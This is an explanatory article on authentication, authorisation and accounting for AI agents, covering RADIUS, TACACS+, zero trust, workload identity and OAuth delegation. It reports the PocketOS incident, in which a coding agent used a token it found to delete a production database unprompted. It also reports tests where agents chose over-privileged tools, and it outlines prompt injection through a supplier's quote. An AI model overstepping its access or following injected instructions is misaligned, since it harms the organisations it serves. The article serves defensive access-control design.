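# Authentication, authorisation and accounting for AI agents inside an organisation and across its external boundary

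## AAA, intranets, extranets and AI agents

Authentication, authorisation and accounting (AAA) are the three functions that network operators use to control access to their systems. Authentication establishes who is connecting, authorisation determines what that party may do, and accounting records what it did and how much it used. The grouping dates from the 1990s, when operators had to manage many dial-up users. Organisations now apply the three functions to nearly everything that staff, partners and programs log in to, from the office Wi-Fi to the payroll database.

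An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses and calls tools until a task is complete. A tool is any operation that the surrounding program can carry out in response to the model's output, such as searching a document store, sending an email or creating a purchase order. Many of these operations reach systems already protected by AAA controls. Engineers designed those controls for people and for programs that do the same thing every time. An agent runs unattended like a program, but it chooses its steps as it works, like a person. How well an existing control works for agents depends on what it checks and when it checks it.

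### A RADIUS login

RADIUS (Remote Authentication Dial In User Service) handles authentication, authorisation and accounting with a handful of messages. Livingston Enterprises, a maker of dial-up equipment, developed it in 1991, and most networks outside mobile telephony still run it. *Remote Authentication Dial In User Service (RADIUS)* (Rigney, Willens and colleagues, 2000) describes three parties: a user, a network access server (the machine that answers the user's connection, originally over a modem) and a RADIUS server that can access a user database. A login works as follows.

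1. The user gives a name and password to the access server.
2. The access server sends the RADIUS server an Access-Request. It contains the name, the password in hidden form, an identifier for the access server and the number of the port in use.
3. The RADIUS server checks the access server first. The two must share a secret, and the RADIUS server silently drops requests from a machine it does not know.
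4. The RADIUS server looks up the user's entry, which lists the conditions for access. The password is always among them. The entry can also restrict the user to particular access servers or ports.
5. If a condition fails, the RADIUS server returns an Access-Reject. If it needs further proof, it returns an Access-Challenge, for example an unpredictable number that the user must encrypt with a smart card. Otherwise it returns an Access-Accept.

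The Access-Accept also carries settings for the connection, such as the type of service, a network address, a traffic filter and a maximum session length. These settings are the authorisation, and they arrive in the same message as the authentication result. If the access server cannot provide the service they describe, it must treat the acceptance as a rejection. Once the connection is open, the access server applies the settings without consulting the RADIUS server about each action the user takes. The same decision therefore allows a user to read a single page or copy an entire file server, within the filter and the time limit.

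*RADIUS Accounting* (Rigney, 2000) specifies the messages used for accounting. When service begins, the access server sends a Start record with the user and the type of service. During the session it can send Interim-Update records, which in practice carry running totals of time and data. When the session ends, it sends a Stop record, which can give the seconds of service, the bytes and packets in each direction, and the reason the session ended. The document lists eighteen such reasons, including a logout, an idle timeout and an administrator's reset. The Start and Stop records share a session identifier, so an auditor can match them. The accounting server must not acknowledge a record until it has stored it, and the access server should keep resending the record until it receives an acknowledgement.

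This gives an operator a dependable account of quantity. A Stop record might show that someone stayed connected for 52 minutes and received 40 megabytes, but it has no field for which files those were. That was enough for billing, which was a large part of the purpose. (Diameter, a later AAA protocol that mobile operators use, can also check a prepaid balance during the session.)

### Who has to trust whom

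In the simplest RADIUS login, one organisation knows the user and runs the equipment, but often these are two organisations. *AAA Authorization Framework* (Vollbrecht, Calhoun and colleagues, 2000) describes the general case. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols, lists the memo as RFC 2904. It was offered as a starting point rather than a definitive architecture, but its roles are still a convenient way to describe an access decision.

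A user who wants a service has an agreement with a user home organisation, which checks whether the user may have the service. The service provider has an AAA server that makes the provider's decision and service equipment that delivers the service. The provider's AAA server does not need information about the individual user, because it relies on an agreement with the home organisation.

A request must satisfy every agreement in the chain. Vollbrecht and colleagues give the example of a user whose home organisation allows access from 9:00 to 11:00 each day, while the provider accepts all of that organisation's requests except between 5:00 and 10:00 on Sundays. On Sundays, the user can therefore connect only from 10:00 to 11:00. Neither organisation needs to see the other's rules.

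The messages can travel in three orders. In the pull sequence, which dial-in services typically follow, the user contacts the service equipment and the equipment queries the AAA server. In the push sequence, the user first obtains a ticket from the AAA server, typically with a time limit, and then presents it to the equipment. Access tokens in today's web services work similarly. In the third sequence, the user contacts the AAA server, which instructs the equipment and reports back. Vollbrecht and colleagues call this the "agent sequence", but by "agent" they mean the AAA server acting as a go-between and applying a policy to the request, not an AI agent.

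The memo also uses two terms that recur throughout access control. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. In the memo's scheme, AAA servers make the decisions and service equipment enforces them, though a small system may do both on one machine.

The memo also compares authentication and authorisation credentials to a passport and an entry visa to explain why they should be separate. A passport identifies its holder and lasts for years. A visa sets out what the holder may do in one country. Usually a different authority issues it, for a shorter period, after seeing the passport. An organisation that has given an AI agent a sound identity has issued the equivalent of a passport, but it still has to decide what the agent is authorised to do.

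### Authorising each command

TACACS+, which Cisco released in 1993, can authorise each command within a session, whereas RADIUS authorises the session as a whole. Network teams use TACACS+ mainly to control the administration of routers and switches, where a single mistyped command can disconnect a building from the network. *The Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) Protocol* (Dahm, Ota and colleagues, 2020) describes it as essentially a suite of three protocols, one for each AAA function, which an operator can deploy separately.

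An operator can set up command authorisation in two ways. With session-based authorisation, the router receives a set of permissions when the administrator logs in and checks each command against them. With command-based authorisation, the router sends the TACACS+ server a request for each command, including the command's name and its arguments in order. The server can approve the request, refuse it, or approve it with different arguments, which the router must use instead. On the equipment that Extreme Networks' *Per-Command Authorization and Accounting* covers, a command that fails authorisation does not run. The operator can also turn on accounting for each command, and the server then logs the command's start and stop times and the client's address.

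This is a closer precedent for AI agents than RADIUS is. Like a router command, a tool call consists of a name followed by arguments, and the program that runs the tools can hold a call until it receives an authorisation decision. The resulting log would list the agent's actions instead of the amount of data transferred.

The precedent has weak points, some of them visible in the specification. TACACS+ has no built-in link between an authentication request and the authorisation requests that follow it. The router reports in one field how it authenticated the user, but the server cannot always verify this, so Dahm and colleagues forbid servers to use the field in policy decisions. This gap is modest for a person at a terminal but wider for an AI agent, because at least two parties are behind the request, the agent and the person who gave it the task. If the server reports an error, the router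 must behave as if it could not reach the server. It may then fall back on local rules, so the organisation needs sensible local rules as well.

An agent's tool calls also differ from an administrator's commands in what their arguments contain. An operator can list the commands that a junior administrator may type. But the argument of a tool call may be a whole email, and a rule that permits the email tool does not determine whether the agent should send a particular email.

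### Intranets, extranets and zero trust

AAA protocols control access at a particular entry point. Organisations have also set a boundary around their systems as a whole. An intranet is the set of systems that an organisation keeps for its own staff and software, such as the document store, the staff directory and the purchasing database. An extranet is a restricted part of those systems opened to named outside parties, such as suppliers or distributors. Construction firms, for instance, set up project extranets where architects and contractors from several companies could share drawings without access to one another's networks. Organisations gave staff broad access and partners narrow access, which they logged for partners.

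The arrangement assumes that anyone inside the network perimeter, which a firewall guards, can be trusted. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-207), explains that, as a result, people who had authenticated once could reach a broad collection of resources, and so could an attacker who got past the perimeter and moved from system to system. Remote work and cloud services made the problem worse, because a company with staff at home and data in rented data centres has no single perimeter to defend.

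Zero trust drops this assumption. A request from inside the organisation's network has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside. Rose and colleagues compare the older model to an airport, where travellers pass one checkpoint and then mix with staff and crew in the terminal, where everyone is trusted to the level of that checkpoint. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, to keep the trusted area behind it as small as possible.

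A policy enforcement point stands in front of each resource and refers requests to a policy decision point. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection. The engine can base its decision on the requester's identity, the software on the requesting device, the time, the location, and any unusual behaviour by the requester. Permission to use one resource does not extend to another. The guide uses "subject" for a requester, a term that covers applications and other non-human entities as well as people, and so includes AI agents.

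The guide is less clear than the slogan about how often access decisions must be made. Its definition of zero trust refers to "per-request access decisions", but under one of its tenets access is granted per session, and trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". That is a reasonable concession to cost and delay when the subject is a person, but an AI agent can do a lot between one evaluation and the next.

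The old boundary still exists, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run zero trust alongside perimeter defences. Even under a thorough version of zero trust, a supplier still gets less access than an employee, but the limit is now set by a policy about that supplier rather than by its location on the network.

### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an AI agent, developers wrap the model in a program that runs a loop. The program sends the model its standing instructions, the user's task and a description of each available tool. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. For a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches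 a limit on steps or cost.

The model never accesses a database or a mail server directly. The surrounding program does that, with whatever credentials the organisation has given it, and a natural place for a policy enforcement point is between the model's output and the program's execution. How much a check there achieves depends on the tools. A call that looks up one contract is easy to judge, but a call that runs a script may contain a hundred actions, and a check on the call alone would miss most of them.

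Two properties of this loop strain the older controls: its speed, and its openness to instructions in the content it processes.

Many AAA controls rest on an unstated assumption that users work at human speed. An administrator types perhaps a few commands a minute, and a colleague has some chance of noticing an odd one before many more follow. An AI agent can make a call every few seconds, work through the night and run in many copies at once. A one-hour session limit therefore permits far more activity than its author expected, and a daily log review may come long after the damage.

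Agents are open to manipulation by content because tool results reach the model as text, in the same input as the user's instructions, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. In an attack known as prompt injection, a document that the agent fetches can therefore redirect it while its credentials stay valid and each access check passes. Of the signals that Rose and colleagues list, departure from usual behaviour comes closest to a defence, but it helps little if the injected text asks for something the agent does every day. People fall for fraudulent letters too, so the difference between agents and people is partly one of degree. But RADIUS and TACACS+, which check who is connecting and what they request, have no way to check what the requester has just read.

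### A purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a pump manufacturer needs 400 valves, and a buyer in its purchasing department gives the job to an AI agent. The agent reads the existing supply contracts on the intranet to find the current prices and terms, then asks three outside suppliers for quotes. Sales staff at two of the suppliers reply by email. The third supplier uses its own AI agent, which logs in to the manufacturer's supplier portal (an extranet), uploads a quote and asks about delivery dates. The manufacturer's agent compares the replies and drafts an order in the purchasing system.

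Inside the manufacturer, somebody has to decide whether the purchasing agent shares the buyer's identity or has its own. The agent needs access to the valve contracts, but probably not to those for steel or legal services. It should be able to draft an order but not place one.

The requests for quotes go outside the organisation. They have to describe the valves but should not reveal what the manufacturer pays the other two suppliers, even though the agent has just read those prices.

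The third supplier's agent crosses the manufacturer's boundary from outside. In the terms of Vollbrecht and colleagues, the manufacturer is now the service provider, the supplier is the home organisation, and the supplier's agent takes the place of the user. The manufacturer has a contract with the supplier but may not know which model the agent runs on, who gave it its task, or whether it has authority to promise a price. The portal can confine the agent to a single folder and log everything it does there. But a few seconds after the agent uploads its quote, the purchasing agent opens the file, which puts the supplier's text in the same input as the confidential contracts.

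## Authentication: which agent is acting, and for whom

When the buyer at the pump manufacturer logs in to the purchasing system, one password check establishes that the buyer is at the keyboard and that the session carries the buyer's authority. When the buyer's AI agent connects to the same system, the agent makes the request on the buyer's authority, so the system has to establish separately which agent is acting and whose authority it is using.

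Authenticating an agent can involve two problems, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. A service must confirm that the agent is the program it claims to be, and that a particular person signed in and meant to give the agent particular permissions. If no person is behind the request, as with an agent that checks stock levels every night, the service only needs to identify the software.

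### Why static API keys fail

The usual shortcut is an API key, a long random string that a program sends with every request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. Gravitee sells tools for managing this kind of access, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

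*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Anyone who holds a key can use it, including a thief. If three agents share a key, the purchasing system can't distinguish them. Organisations tend to put off replacing a key because they have to find every program that uses it, so a leaked key may keep working for years.

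### Issuing a workload identity

The alternative is a workload identity, an identifier and cryptographic credential that an organisation issues to a running piece of software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open-source project, publishes the most established specifications for this. The IETF's WIMSE working group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is writing internet standards that overlap substantially with SPIFFE's specifications.

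SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, a widely used implementation, issues an identity. SPIRE has a central server and a small helper program on each machine. The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI agents, so "node daemon" is clearer here. The purchasing agent would get its identity as follows.

1. An administrator registers the agent with the SPIRE server. The entry pairs an identifier, such as `spiffe://pumps.example/purchasing-agent`, with properties that the running program must have, for instance a particular Unix user ID. The first part of the identifier, `pumps.example`, is the trust domain: the set of systems that accept identities from this issuer.
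2. The node daemon starts on the machine that will host the agent and proves to the server which machine that is. On Amazon's cloud, it presents an identity document that Amazon issued for the machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
3. The server gives the daemon a credential of its own and the registration entries for that machine. The daemon then asks the server to sign a credential for each registered program and stores the results.
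4. The purchasing agent's program asks the daemon for its identity over a local connection. The daemon finds out from the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
5. If the properties match a registration entry, the daemon hands over the credential.

The SPIFFE specification, *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, deliberately requires no password or other authentication token from the program in step 4. The daemon instead relies on the operating system to identify the calling process. This avoids the old problem of where to store the secret that a program needs to fetch its other secrets.

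The credential is usually an X.509 certificate, the format that websites use to prove their identity. It contains the agent's identifier, a public key and an expiry time. The matching private key stays on the agent's side. Kasselman and colleagues require credentials to expire and recommend a short lifetime, with automatic renewal before expiry.

When renewing a credential, the issuer can also recheck the agent by examining the software's integrity and configuration and the state of the machine. Depending on the result, the issuer can refuse the credential, shorten its life or change its attributes. If the manufacturer finds that a machine has been compromised, it can stop renewing the credential and let it expire.

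### Proving possession of the key

A certificate is not secret, so the agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key. The common method is mutual TLS, a form of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the website presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both ends present one and prove that they hold the matching keys as the connection opens.

This works well when the agent connects directly to the contract store. But many organisations route traffic through proxies or load balancers, which end one encrypted connection and open another. The contract store then receives the proxy's certificate and has no direct proof of which agent sent the request.

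Under WIMSE, an agent sends each request with a workload identity token, which contains its identifier and public key, and a signature made for that request. In one format, the workload proof token, the signature covers the recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. In another, based on HTTP Message Signatures, it covers the request's method, target and content, so a proxy cannot alter them unnoticed.

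Someone who steals only the identity token cannot use it, because each request needs a fresh signature. An attacker who captures a whole signed request could still try to resend it, so the recipient has to reject expired and repeated requests. SPIFFE also has a simpler token that works for anyone who holds it, so the SPIFFE project recommends certificates wherever possible and accepts the token mainly where a proxy leaves no other option.

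The WIMSE formats were still drafts in mid-2026. At the July IETF meeting, the working group was addressing last-call comments on the credentials draft. The proof-token draft had not advanced since the previous meeting, though the hope was to finish it before the next one. An organisation that wants a settled standard today would use SPIFFE certificates and mutual TLS.

### One identity per agent

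Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier of this kind. But SPIRE identifies processes, and one process can host many agents. Agents that share a process all receive the same identity unless the operator separates them.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, describes how all of a customer's agents on a hosted platform come to share one credential. Staff create agents as they need them, perhaps one for each chat channel or code repository. The person creating an agent usually has no right to issue credentials at the services it will use, so in practice nobody issues the agent its own.

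Carleton proposes that an administrator at each service approve the platform's issuer once per customer. The platform then signs a short-lived statement for each agent, containing an identifier it never reuses, and the service accepts a new agent the first time it appears. This would let the service tell agents apart again, but only as reliably as the platform does.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

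Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to any credential. Anything in a model's input can appear in its output, and an attacker can use prompt injection to request it. A developer who pastes an API key into an agent's standing instructions therefore exposes the key to anyone who can add text to the model's input.

The separation is fairly easy because the program that runs the tools can add the credential after the model outputs a tool call. A stronger design also moves long-lived credentials out of that program and into a credential broker, also called a token vault.

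Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing system is old and accepts only an API key. When the model outputs a call to draft an order, the program passes the call to the broker and proves its workload identity. The broker checks that this agent may use the purchasing system, adds the key, makes the call and returns the result. The static key still exists, but it is kept in one guarded place. In the version Otsuka and colleagues describe, the program holds only a handle, a reference that is useless anywhere else. Some vaults instead return a short-lived token for a single call. South recommends a similar gateway for old systems, which exchanges the agent's modern token for whatever credential the old system accepts.

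The separation is easy to undo by accident. If the agent can run scripts under the same user ID as its own program, a script may match the properties the node daemon checks and receive the agent's credential. Scripts therefore need a separate environment with a different user ID and no access to the daemon.

With a broker, injected text cannot extract the key, but the purchasing system is less well protected because the text can still lead the model to request a call that the broker will carry out. The attacker has to work through the agent, within whatever limits the broker enforces.

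### Impersonation and delegation

A service that has identified the software must still establish the buyer's authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020), an IETF standard, distinguishes two ways to pass that authority to an agent. Under impersonation, the agent receives the buyer's rights, possibly with limits on time or scope, and a service cannot tell the agent from the buyer. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the buyer.

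Impersonation is easy to set up because the agent reuses the buyer's session or password, and every existing system works unchanged. But the buyer is allowed to place orders, while the agent should only draft them, and the purchasing system cannot enforce that difference if both appear as the buyer. If a bad order is placed, the log attributes it to the buyer even if the agent placed it. South describes this gap in today's logs and finds it hardest to close for agents that operate a web browser. These agents use the page as a person would, so the website may be unable to distinguish them from people.

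Delegation usually relies on OAuth 2.0, the framework behind prompts to let an app read someone's calendar. An authorisation server issues access tokens that other services accept. The agent sends the buyer to this server in a web browser, where the buyer signs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access. The server returns a one-time code to the agent, which exchanges it for an access token, authenticating with its own workload credential. The server has then authenticated both the buyer and the agent, and the agent never receives the buyer's password.

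### A token for the purchasing agent

Access tokens often take the form of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of statements known as claims. A token that lets the purchasing agent read contracts for the buyer might contain these:

```json
{
  "sub": "buyer-217@pumps.example",
  "client_id": "spiffe://pumps.example/purchasing-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://pumps.example/purchasing-agent"
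  },
  "aud": "https://contracts.pumps.example",
  "exp": 1796120100
}
```

- `sub`, the subject, is the buyer, on whose behalf the agent is acting.
- `client_id` is the software that requested the token.
- `act`, the actor, is the party now using the buyer's authority.
- `aud`, the audience, is the service that should accept the token. The purchasing system should reject it.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:15 UTC on 1 December 2026.

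A real token would also name its issuer and list the operations it permits, which are a matter for authorisation. The authorisation server signs the whole token, so the contract store can detect any change.

The agent appears twice because the two claims have different origins. Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent by `client_id` and the user by `sub`, and require services to consider both. The `act` claim comes from Jones's standard, which uses it to mark delegation explicitly. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types. A service that reads only `sub` will treat the agent as if it were the buyer, so the delegation becomes impersonation again even though the token is correct.

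### Token exchange and chains of agents

An agent can also obtain such a token by exchanging existing tokens. In Jones's protocol, the agent sends the authorisation server a `subject_token`, which represents the buyer, and an `actor_token`, which represents the agent. The server validates both and applies its policy. The buyer's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which states who may act for the buyer, and the server can check the agent against it.

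If the request contains only a subject token, the new token has the buyer as its subject and no actor, so whoever uses it is impersonating the buyer rather than acting as a delegate. Even if the request also contains an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties, so an organisation that wants delegation has to configure the server for it.

The same mechanism can record a chain. Suppose the purchasing agent hands the contract search to a second agent that specialises in reading contracts. The second agent exchanges the token it received for a new one addressed to the contract store. The relevant claims would be:

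```json
{
  "sub": "buyer-217@pumps.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://pumps.example/contract-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://pumps.example/purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, the contract reader. The `act` inside it identifies the purchasing agent, which acted earlier. In a longer chain, each earlier actor would be nested one level deeper.

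Jones requires a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the contract store can log that the purchasing agent took part but may not grant or refuse access on that basis. Suppose the manufacturer also runs an agent that answers suppliers' questions, and wants the contract reader to work for the purchasing agent but never for the supplier-facing one. The authorisation server has to apply this rule when the contract reader asks for the exchange, because the contract store cannot apply it from the nested claims.

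The history is also weak evidence, because the agents in the chain do not sign their own steps and the contract store has to trust that the authorisation server recorded them correctly. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain over several exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

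### Putting the owner in the credential

*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft by two Huawei engineers, proposes recording the agent's owner earlier, in the workload credential itself. This "dual-identity credential" contains identifiers and public keys for both the agent and its owner, who may be a person or an organisation. The owner can sign the agent's request before the agent submits it, or act as a gateway that inspects every request on its way to the issuer, or the issuer can contact the owner and wait for a signed reply.

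In one example from the proposal, an agent working for Alice in research and development asks to connect to a campus network. A credential that identifies only the agent might get it guest access or no access. If the credential also identifies Alice, the network can assign the agent to her department's segment. This login happens before the agent can present an OAuth token to any service, so the proposal covers a case that OAuth does not.

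Ni and Liu also note that a compromised agent could persuade its owner to sign a malicious request, and that a gateway that approves everything is a single point of failure. The design also fits poorly with an agent that takes requests from a whole department, because the credential names the same owner no matter who gives the instructions. The service would still need a token for each task.

### The dispute over existing standards

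Kasselman and colleagues argue that AI agents are workloads, and that existing standards can serve them with modest additions. Their draft combines SPIFFE, WIMSE, OAuth and a system for sharing security alerts, and introduces no new protocol. The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Several of these companies sell identity products built on the same standards, so the authors have both practical experience and a commercial interest in the conclusion.

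Kasselman and colleagues announced the first version of their draft in March 2026, and version 03 followed on 6 July. The WIMSE working group has since adopted the work, and by 9 September the IETF listed their draft as replaced by a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, but the document is not a standard and any part of it may still change.

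Otsuka and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that identity infrastructure for agents "must be designed from first principles". They argue that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that delegation is a single step from one client to one service, whereas agents act long after the person has left and call services that call other services. In their view, organisations that apply OAuth unmodified end up with impersonation or overly broad API keys.

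The point about consent is too strong, because OAuth has long had a flow, the client credentials grant, in which software obtains a token on its own behalf with no person present. An OpenID protocol called CIBA can also send an approval request to the buyer's phone while the agent works elsewhere. The remaining difficulty is when the need for approval arises partway through a task. Kasselman and colleagues concede that CIBA fits this case poorly and that it may need further design work.

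Otsuka and colleagues make a stronger case about delegation chains. OAuth token exchange has been able to record several steps of delegation since 2020, but a service at the end of a chain still has no standard way to verify the whole path. The drafts by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness address that gap. Both extend OAuth, which suggests that the fault can be fixed without replacing it.

Some of their criticism of the Kasselman draft is out of date. They reviewed version 00, in which the security considerations section was a placeholder. That section has text in version 03, but it mostly refers readers to the security advice for the underlying standards and contains no threat analysis specific to agents. They also credit the draft with dual-identity credentials, which are Ni and Liu's proposal and do not appear in version 03. Their own survey also weakens the case for starting afresh,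 because it rates workload identity under SPIFFE and WIMSE as production-ready and reports that the payments company Block already runs it together with OAuth.

Some of the better objections came from inside the working group. According to the minutes of a June meeting, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought it read like a "shopping list of standards", and asked whether WIMSE could handle an agent's tool calls alone or would always need OAuth. At the July IETF meeting, one participant opposed the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads, and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. The question is fair for an agent on an employee's laptop or a rented platform, where the organisation may have no node daemon to attest to its identity.

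South's position between the two camps fits the evidence best. Existing standards work well inside a single trust domain while the user is present. They work less well when an agent crosses into another organisation, runs unattended for days or serves several people with different permissions. SPIFFE in particular depends on control of the machines, which an outside company does not share. Inside the manufacturer, existing standards let the purchasing agent have its own identity and act visibly for the buyer. The survey figures on shared keys suggest that many organisations have yet to do even this.

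### Valid credentials, changed plan

Prompt injection leaves all of these credentials valid. Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload credential authenticates "the container and not the content". If the third supplier's quote contains an instruction to include the other suppliers' prices in the reply, and the purchasing agent follows it, the token still correctly names the buyer and the agent.

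Stricter checks on the agent's software would catch a swapped model or an edited instruction, but not injected text. Before each credential renewal, an issuer could compare hashes of the model's weights and standing instructions with those of the approved versions. Injected text changes neither, and it may arrive seconds after a successful check. Special hardware can prove that a machine is running the approved code, but this would not reveal the injection because the agent runs the same code when it follows injected text.

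The token also contains nothing to check the agent's plan against. It identifies the buyer but doesn't mention the 400 valves. Kasselman and colleagues call the task the agent's "mission" and expect a planning step to translate it into the permissions the agent needs, but they leave the method out of scope. Even if the token included the buyer's request word for word, the contract store still couldn't determine whether the agent was looking up a competitor's price to compare it or to give it away.

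## Authorisation: limiting an agent to its task

Once the contract store has identified the agent and the buyer it is calling for, it still has to decide what the call may do. For staff, organisations usually decide this by role. At the pump manufacturer, everyone in purchasing can read every supply contract, including those for steel and legal services, because maintaining a separate list for each buyer would be too much work. This is tolerable because people leave most of their permissions unused. A buyer who needs a valve price, for example, has no reason to open the legal contracts.

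An AI agent may try any path that its permissions allow. If a valve contract lacks a price, the agent may request a search of the whole store or an export of the purchasing database, because either could move the task forward. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. Such tests deliberately offer both a sufficient tool and a more privileged one, so the figure indicates a tendency rather than how often agents do this in everyday work.

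Agents often start with more access than their tasks require. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically configure an agent once, with every tool its role might need, and that it then holds all of them during every task. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) says that a misconfigured permission may do more damage with an agent than with an ordinary service account, because an agent can work across several systems in one task.

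### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing.

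PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, confirmed the main facts without naming its customer. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it chose deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

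Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project, and this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the right scope existed but that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's API also ran the deletion immediately, whereas its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

Crane reported that the agent had also deleted the backups, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

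A token restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume, whatever commands the agent ran. No attacker was involved. Nobody had given the agent the token, so a review of its approved tools would have missed the danger. An agent that can run commands on a machine effectively has the authority of every credential it can find there.

### Employee, insider or untrusted code

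How much access an agent should start with depends partly on how the organisation regards it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has compared agents to employees. He argued on a podcast with Reid Hoffman that organisations should give agents identities, permissions, sandboxes and auditable policies, according to The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella says AI agents need identities, permissions, and audits like employees*. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) similarly recommends treating AI as "a teammate, not a threat", but warns that some agents may become double agents.

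In October 2026 Nadella made a warier comparison, arguing that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

Security engineers often trust agents less than that. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* treats agents as "untrusted requesters", which can request changes but hold no credentials and never contact the infrastructure directly.

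All three positions call for identities, limits and logs. They differ mainly in what happens when no specific rule covers a request. An employee may do whatever the role allows and is held accountable afterwards. A powerful insider also has broad access, but the company restricts the most damaging operations and watches for misuse. Untrusted code can do only what a rule permits.

The employee comparison is the weakest guide to permissions. Employees show restraint partly because they know what a production database is for and partly because they could lose their jobs, and an organisation can't count on either with an agent. Treating an agent as untrusted code and refusing permissions by default leads to more interruptions and failed tasks, because an agent's needs emerge as it works, whereas a company can work out in advance what ordinary code needs. Those problems seem worth accepting for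 operations that delete, pay or send. The insider comparison is more useful for the authority that an agent still has after those restrictions.

### The intersection rule

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a task grant as part of a user's authority, delegated to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An agent's effective authority is then whatever the user, the agent, the task and the current context all permit:

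effective authority = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ C

Each letter stands for the set of operations that one source permits, and ∩ means that an operation must be in every set to be allowed. The AAA framework from 2000 combined the rules of a home organisation and a service provider in the same way.

Suppose the buyer may draft and approve orders of up to £50,000. The purchasing agent may draft orders of up to £5,000, and the valve task covers three suppliers and orders of up to £2,000.

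| Source of the limit | Operations | Largest order | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Draft, approve | £50,000 | Any |
| Agent | Draft | £5,000 | Any |
| Task | Draft | £2,000 | Three named |
| Context | Any, while the task is open | No further limit | Any |
| Effective authority | Draft, while the task is open | £2,000 | Three named |

The agent can draft a £1,800 order with one of the three suppliers. A £2,400 order fails because it exceeds the task limit. The agent cannot approve even a £100 order, although the buyer could. If the manufacturer cuts the buyer's limit to £1,000 during the task, the agent's limit falls with it. This works only if the purchasing system looks up the buyer's current limit instead of relying on an old copy in a token.

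*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) shows how to add such a rule without rewriting existing policies. Its system runs the organisation's usual access check and a separate check on the agent's delegation and scope. Both must succeed, so the agent's rules can only remove permissions.

The rule also prevents one kind of confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use legitimate authority that they themselves lack. A trainee who may read only the valve contracts can't get the steel prices by asking an agent that has access to both. Sometimes the organisation wants an agent to use information that the user can't see, for example to check a trainee's order against a confidential budget. It can put that check in a separate service that returns only a yes or no. An agent that runs every night without a user has no U in the formula, so its own limits need to be tighter.

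The intersection applies to one operation at a time. Ten orders of £1,900 would each pass, so limiting the total requires a spending budget. Reading confidential prices and then emailing a supplier can do harm, even though each step may be harmless alone. Noyan therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations to the limits from the agent's role and task. Information-flow control goes further by tracking where the data may go.

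### OAuth scopes

An OAuth access token usually expresses permissions as scopes, short strings such as `orders.draft` that a service defines in advance. The buyer approves a set of scopes, and the service checks each request against them.

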